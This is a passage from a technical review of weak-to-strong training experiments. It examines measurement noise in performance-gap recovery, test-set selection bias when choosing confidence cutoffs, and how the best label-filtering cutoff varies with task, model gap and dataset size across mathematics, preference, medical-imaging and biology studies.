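### When the gap is only a few questions wide

In Guo and Yang's GSM8K experiment, the supervisor, Llama 2 7B, scored 5.8% and the 13B ceiling model scored 7.4%. The gap of 1.6 percentage points is about 21 test questions, so each extra correct answer raises PGR by nearly 0.05. The sampled filter raised PGR from 0.239 to 0.434, a gain of about four correct answers. The standard error of one student's score is 0.7 percentage points, which is equivalent to more than 0.4 in PGR.

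The gap here is about 2.4 times its standard error by Wang's rule, or 1.7 times if the two models' results are uncorrelated. Since the true gap might be close to zero, dividing by it could give almost any PGR, and the error formula above no longer applies.

When Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 8B, the gap was one point, or about 13 questions. The unfiltered student had an accuracy of 9.2% and a PGR of −2.43, while the student trained on the full reweighted set had an accuracy of 12.4% and a PGR of 0.85.

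### Choosing the best cutoff on the test set

The highest of several noisy scores is probably too high. If all eight cutoffs were equally good, the highest measured accuracy among the eight students would exceed their true accuracy by about one standard error on average, which is roughly 20 points of PGR in three of the four sweeps. The bias is smaller when one cutoff is better than the others. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, the eight filtered students average a PGR of 86%, so if the cutoff made no difference, the reported peak of 98.6% would be about 13 points too high.

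Scores on the larger MATH test show signs of this bias. Shi and colleagues scored 13 DeepSeek students on both tests, including ten trained with relabelled questions. For the eight students with a PGR of at least 100% on the small test, accuracy was on average 0.8 points lower on the larger test. For the other five, it was 0.3 points lower. The best student on the small test was not the best on the larger one.

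Burns and colleagues studied a similar choice, when to stop training. Stopping at the best test accuracy, rather than at the end of training, raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. They treated the gain as evidence that students overfit to weak labels, not as a usable method, and noted that noisy evaluation may slightly inflate the best scores. They also held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, which limits such inflation in their main results. In a sweep, one could choose the cutoff on half of the test questions and measure its PGR on the other half.

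### Why a student can beat the ceiling

Chance and selection can push PGR above 100%, but the ceiling may also be too low. On mathematics, the ceiling model learns from the benchmark's reference solutions, while the students learn from solutions written by a language model, which differ in style as well as correctness.

The style of the training solutions can matter a great deal. *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023) found that models did significantly better after training on finer-grained, step-by-step solutions from the PRM800K dataset than on the original MATH solutions. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral scored 44.1% on GSM8K after training on the reference solutions and about 61% after training on model-written ones.

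Part of the reason may be that a model learns more from text that resembles its own, as *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) suggests. The paper measured how predictable different solutions were to Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. Text by other language models was much more predictable to both than human-written answers, and models trained on answers from advanced language models did better.

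A student trained on some wrong labels could therefore beat a ceiling model trained on none, because the student's training solutions are easier to learn from. A fairer ceiling would use model-written solutions to the same questions, all with correct final answers.

### What a reliable report would include

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error with every score. When comparing two models, he also recommends reporting the difference in their scores on the same questions, its confidence interval and the correlation between the models' scores. A report on a sweep of cutoffs also needs several training runs per cutoff and the accuracies used to compute each PGR. Yang and colleagues used accuracy in their main results because they found differences in PGR between supervisors uninformative.

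Testing each student several times per question would also help. Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. This gives a single answer per question but doesn't remove the noise. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding turns each chance into a definite right or wrong, and the score varies as much as it would with one random answer per question.

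Averaging over several random answers per question reduces the error. On the same 500 MATH questions, Wang found that the error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the error due to randomness in the answers. At a ratio of one half, ten answers per question would cut the standard error for Llama 3 from 2.0 points to about 1.1, or from 22 points of PGR to about 12.

Choosing models with a wide gap helps even more. Shi and colleagues would have needed about 20,000 test questions, with one answer each, to measure PGR for Llama 3 on GSM8K to within 5 points, while the existing 1,319 were enough for DeepSeek.

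## How the curve depends on task, model gap and dataset size

The GSM8K measurements are too noisy to locate the peak, but the two MATH curves clearly differ. Recovery on MATH peaked at a 70% cutoff for Llama 3 and at 30%, the loosest cutoff tested, for DeepSeek, most likely because DeepSeek's supervisor produced far fewer correct labels. There is too little evidence to tell whether the gap between the weak and strong models moves the peak. Dataset size probably matters, but none of the research groups repeated a sweep on the same task with more questions.

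### Task and label quality

The last column assumes that each supervisor does as well on the training questions as on the test.

| Sweep | Weak accuracy | Best cutoff | Questions in pool | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 70% | 7,000 | about 5,200 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 70% | 7,000 | about 3,400 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 70% | 6,000 | about 1,400 |
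| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 30% | 6,000 | about 700 |

The best cutoff was loosest for the least accurate supervisor, even though its labels contained the most errors to remove.

This is possible under the effective-label formula, because a lower cutoff can still discard more labels. For the earlier example of a calibrated two-class supervisor with 75% accuracy, the best cutoff was 67% confidence, which discarded a third of the labels. Another calibrated supervisor might be unsure more often, with only 67% of its labels correct. If its confidence scores become steadily less common from 50% to 100%, its best cutoff is 62.5%, which discards 44% of the labels.

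A 30% cutoff for DeepSeek on MATH may discard a larger share of questions than a 70% cutoff for Llama 3 on GSM8K. This is a guess, because Shi and colleagues didn't publish the share of questions kept at each cutoff.

#### Too few usable questions

A perfect filter would keep only the 700 or so questions that DeepSeek's supervisor answers correctly, enough for about 11 updates over two passes in batches of 128, so a strict cutoff would leave very little to train on. The other sweeps fit this explanation. The best and worst cutoffs differ by only 2 to 4 points of accuracy where the supervisor gets more than 3,000 questions right, but by 9 to 12 points where it gets fewer than 1,500 right.

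This could explain DeepSeek's early decline only if raising the cutoff from 30% to 40% removes many questions, all of them ones where the most common answer came up exactly three times in ten. There could well be many such questions, since the supervisor gets only one MATH question in nine right.

#### Differences in self-agreement

How often a model repeats an answer depends on the model and its prompt. Shi and colleagues included a solved example in Llama's GSM8K prompt but gave DeepSeek no examples. The same cutoff can therefore mean different things for the two supervisors.

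If DeepSeek's self-agreement poorly predicts which MATH answers are correct, a stricter cutoff mostly discards data without making the labels much more accurate, so the loosest cutoff would be best. The 4.4-point gain over the unfiltered baseline doesn't rule this out, since voting may have produced the gain. Overconfidence alone is a less likely explanation, because it lets more wrong labels pass the cutoff and would usually favour a stricter one.

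#### Lost hard questions

DeepSeek's supervisor can solve fewer MATH questions than Llama's, so its most confident labels are probably on easier questions. Both students are evaluated on the same test, so this would put the DeepSeek student at a greater disadvantage. Relabelling the discarded questions helped DeepSeek most on MATH, which fits this explanation, but relabelling would also help if the student just had too few examples.

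The number and accuracy of the labels at each cutoff would help separate these explanations.

### Sweeps on other tasks

A strict cutoff did much better on the chat-preference data of Afzali and colleagues, who also tested cutoffs looser than the top 30% and 40%. The table shows how often, in per cent, the reward model preferred the trained student's replies. Weak accuracy is the share of the weak model's judgements that match human labels.

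| Supervisor and student | Data | Weak accuracy | Top 30% | Top 40% | Top 50% | Top 75% | All | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M, 1.3B | Harmless | 69.1 | 72.3 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 67.4 | 66.2 |
| | Helpful | 64.2 | 70.1 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| | Both | 63.8 | 67.7 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen 0.5B, 7B | Harmless | 65.3 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
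| | Helpful | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.2 | 55.2 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 54.4 |
| | Both | 63.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 61.8 |

One of the two strictest cutoffs gave the best result in every row. On average, training on the most confident 30% of weak labels beat training on the full set by 3.3 points for OPT and 6.1 for Qwen. Afzali and colleagues report that results get worse if the cutoff is too strict or too loose, but the published results don't go below 30%, so the best cutoff could be stricter than that.

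These results fit OpenAI's finding that strict filtering helped when about 60% of the labels were correct. By the effective-label formula, the top 30% of a pool that is 64% accurate provides more effective labels than the whole pool if at least 76% of the retained labels are correct. For a pool that is 69% accurate, 85% of the retained labels would have to be correct.

The differences between neighbouring cutoffs are uncertain because each setting was run only once. In the main experiments, Afzali and colleagues split the test set into thirds, and the scores on the three parts typically had a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points. But the overall trend is consistent, since keeping the top 30% beat keeping the top 75% in every row.

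Another study of preference data supports the idea that the best confidence cutoff can be lower when labels are noisier. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) tests cutoffs of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. On data about helpful and harmless replies, 0.70 was best when 20% of the labels were wrong, and 0.60 was best when 30% or 40% were. The cutoff applied to model-generated labels that helped set the weights of other training examples, so it affected the final model less directly than a cutoff in a weak-to-strong sweep would.

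On Reddit summaries with 20% noise, the model's win rate peaked at the middle of the three cutoffs (54.6%, 61.6% and 50.9%). With 30% noise, the win rates at the two lower cutoffs were almost equal, at 61.0% and 61.1%.

On competition mathematics, performance also peaked at a middle cutoff. In *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), a student, Qwen3.5-4B, learned from a teacher model's feedback only on problems where enough of the teacher's five trial attempts passed a check. Requiring three passes gave the best scores on all three benchmarks, 1.9 to 3.7 points higher than training with no minimum. Requiring all five lowered the score on one benchmark to 52.0%, compared with 54.3% with no minimum.

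Every run had 99 training steps, so the fall can't be due to shorter training. However, two of the benchmarks are editions of AIME, which has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 3.3 points on one of them means only one more problem solved. The setup also differs from weak-to-strong training because it uses distillation, which normally passes knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one.

### The gap between the models

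To test how the gap between the models affects the peak, one would keep the supervisor and its labels fixed and repeat the sweep with students of different sizes. Changing the supervisor would also change the accuracy of the labels.

A larger student could need either a stricter or a looser cutoff. Shi and colleagues argue that strong models easily overfit to wrong labels, which suggests a stricter one. But a larger student can also learn more from hard questions, which a strict cutoff tends to discard.

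The closest evidence comes from the SciQ runs by Shi and colleagues, which used two student sizes but only one cutoff. The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets, both in per cent.

| Student | Weak supervisor | Unfiltered | 60% cutoff | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 83.8 | 87.3 (56.5) | 87.7 (62.9) | 90.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 83.8 | 88.6 (49.5) | 89.4 (57.7) | 93.5 |

Testing a single cutoff can show whether filtering helped, but not where recovery peaks. Given the table, the 7B student could do best at 60% and the 14B student at 90%, or the reverse. The larger student's bigger gain therefore doesn't mean it would benefit from a stricter cutoff. Finding a peak between two cutoffs takes at least three points on the curve for each student.

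The gains are also small. Every score is a multiple of 0.1%, which suggests the test had 1,000 questions. Each student's score would then have a standard error of about one point, or 17 points of PGR for the 7B student and 10 for the 14B student. With the same supervisor and 14B student, Hao Lang and colleagues got an unfiltered score 0.5 points lower, a difference not much smaller than the filter's gain of 0.8.

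Shi and colleagues ran short sweeps on PAWS and ETHICS, with four cutoffs for each of the same two students. These come closer to a proper test, but the differences were too small to locate a peak. In the chess runs by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the larger student did best with a looser cutoff. The smaller student's performance dipped at that cutoff, but it also dipped there with correct labels.

#### Gains from confidence weighting

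Afzali and colleagues also tested their confidence weighting on students of four sizes in each model family. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, over an earlier method that gives all weak judgements equal weight.

| Family and data | Smallest student | Second smallest | Second largest | Largest student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, helpful and harmless | +3.2 | +1.8 | +4.8 | +4.6 |
| OPT, summaries | +14.8 | +7.5 | +7.5 | +3.1 |
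| Qwen, helpful and harmless | +7.5 | +10.0 | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen, summaries | +6.6 | +6.6 | +4.3 | +1.2 |

The OPT students range from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and the Qwen students from 1.5 to 14 billion. In three of the four rows, the largest student gained least. Uncertain labels may therefore harm larger students less.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the earlier method trains its supervisor differently, and on the helpful and harmless data, that kind of supervisor agreed with human labels only 52% to 57% of the time. Some of the gain therefore comes from better labels rather than from the weighting. Second, the score compares each student with its own earlier version, which leaves large students less room to improve.

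#### Student size in medical imaging

Student size made little difference when Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, trained six image classifiers with 8 to 89 million parameters on labels from BiomedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. When weak labels made up most of the training data, the students' AUC on tissue images was between 0.841 and 0.865. Xu, James and Ryu conclude that the quality of the supervisor's labels limits performance more than student size does.

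However, these students were smaller than their supervisor, which has about 400 million parameters. A strong pretrained student may already know enough to correct some of its supervisor's mistakes, and that advantage could grow with the student's size.

### Dataset size

A cutoff that keeps a tenth of the questions leaves 600 from a pool of 6,000 and 6,000 from a pool of 60,000. If the student needs some minimum number of examples, the cutoff can therefore be stricter when the pool is larger.

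The effective-label formula implies that the best retained fraction is the same for any pool size, but it assumes that errors are random. Xu and colleagues divide a student's error into a part that shrinks with more examples and a part that comes from the supervisor's systematic mistakes, which more weak labels don't reduce.

Suppose the first part is 2/√n, where n is the number of retained examples. Suppose also that a loose cutoff keeps 80% of the pool and leaves a systematic error of 10%, while a strict cutoff keeps 20% and leaves 5%.

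| Questions in pool | Total error, loose cutoff | Total error, strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.1% | 19.1% |
| 2,000 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 10,000 | 12.2% | 9.5% |

With 1,000 questions, the student benefits more from extra data than from cleaner labels, but with 10,000 cleaner labels help more, so the strict cutoff is better. It works only if the supervisor has low confidence in the labels it systematically gets wrong.

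#### Experiments with different amounts of data

A small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows that too few examples can prevent weak-to-strong gains. The student was a simple neural network trained on unfiltered weak labels. With 75 examples, it fitted its training set perfectly but did about as well as its supervisor on the test. With 2,000, it did better than its supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early but got worse when training continued too long.

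The student trained on 75 examples had already learned its training set, so it needed more examples. Extra passes through the same data would not have helped it, though they might have helped in the smallest chess runs.

Comparing studies also suggests that pool size matters. Afzali and colleagues started with about 25,000 pairs of replies for each of the two smaller datasets and 50,000 for the combined one. Their top 30% contained between 7,300 and 14,900 pairs, more than Shi and colleagues had before filtering, which may be why such a strict cutoff worked well. But the tasks also differ, and choosing between two replies is much simpler than writing a solution to a mathematics problem.

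The combined dataset allows an imperfect comparison of dataset sizes within one study. It is twice as large as either of its parts, but its best cutoff was no stricter. With OPT, keeping the top 40% worked best on the combined data, while keeping the top 30% worked best on each part. On the combined data, the results for these two cutoffs differed by only half a point, and combining two kinds of preference changes the task as well as the amount of data.

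In the earlier experiments with rule-based labels, larger datasets didn't consistently gain more from filtering either.

#### Discarding labels from a very large pool

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, tested label selection on 351,000 written solutions to biology questions, such as whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another. They trained Qwen3-4B as a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Several Qwen3 models, from 1.7B to 32B, labeled each step as weak supervisors, and the student trained on the majority label. The supervisors could use the correct final answer, and some were larger than the student, so this is only partly a weak-to-strong experiment.

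The team sorted the steps into four groups by how much the supervisors agreed on the step itself and on the 20 most similar steps. Training only on steps with high agreement on both measures used about 62% of the labels. It gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 64% on a type of cell that was absent from training, almost the same as the 64.0% from training on all the labels.

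In another run, 100,000 selected solutions gave a score of about 64.5%. The team aimed for equal shares of all four groups, including steps with low consensus on both measures, so this was not a strict confidence cutoff. Keeping some uncertain labels may have helped. The team didn't test a range of consensus cutoffs, so the results don't show how many more labels it could have discarded.

### Label accuracy and student performance

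More accurate labels may not always produce a better student, which makes a good cutoff harder to find. Li and Cai (2026) explain why in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, which studies linear students, such as a simple classifier trained on a pretrained model's fixed representation. Such a student can learn only the patterns that its representation captures, so it inherits the supervisor's mistakes that follow those patterns and filters out the rest.

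In the simplest version of their theory,

student error = error with correct labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error

with all errors measured as mean squared error. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 4, all of which the student inherits, and another has an error of 9, of which the student inherits only 1. The less accurate supervisor produces the better student. Li and Cai give an example in which supervisors have the same average error in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

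They also show that unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell whether training will help. In two constructed cases, the questions and weak labels are identical but the correct answers differ. The student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in the first case and 3 lower in the second. Telling the cases apart requires some correct labels. The number of correct labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student's representation.

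In simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly across patterns, and 0.34 when they were more structured. Li and Cai leave open how often this happens in practice. Their theory doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a large model, or how a cutoff changes the set of training questions. But it shows why two sets of labels with the same accuracy could train students of different quality.

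Xu and colleagues observed such differences with real models. They replaced BiomedCLIP's mistakes with the same proportion of random ones and trained students on both sets of labels. BiomedCLIP's real mistakes lowered AUC by 0.09 to 0.11 more than random ones on tissue images, and by 0.08 to 0.20 more on skin images. On chest X-rays with 15 labels, AUC was 0.03 to 0.04 higher with the real mistakes than with random ones. BiomedCLIP's rough distinction between normal and abnormal X-rays still carried some information about individual diseases.

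Measured label accuracy can also be misleading when the reference labels are unreliable. In the preference sweep by Afzali and colleagues, weak judgements agreed with human ones only 63% to 69% of the time, but training on all the weak judgements produced a better student than training on the human labels in five of six cases. The students were judged by a reward model, which may favour more consistent labels even where people disagree with them.

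Chan and colleagues found that a larger annotator didn't produce a better student. The student's average F1 score was 68.6% with labels from a 4B model and 68.5% with labels from a 32B model. They had no ground-truth step labels to check the annotators against, so the two annotators may have been equally accurate.

Chan and colleagues also found mixed results for uncertain labels on a different biology task, which links genetic variants to disease. They used two measures of gene similarity to find neighbouring steps. With protein sequences, training only on the least reliable group gave 85.2% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for the most reliable group. With data on how cells change when a gene is suppressed, the order reversed, with 80.3% for the least reliable group and 82.4% for the most reliable. Combining these two groups gave the highest accuracy of the seven combinations tested under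 both measures, at 86.2% with protein sequences and 85.5% with the cell data. The researchers suggest that the least reliable group contains some difficult but correctly labelled steps, which a strict cutoff would discard along with the errors.
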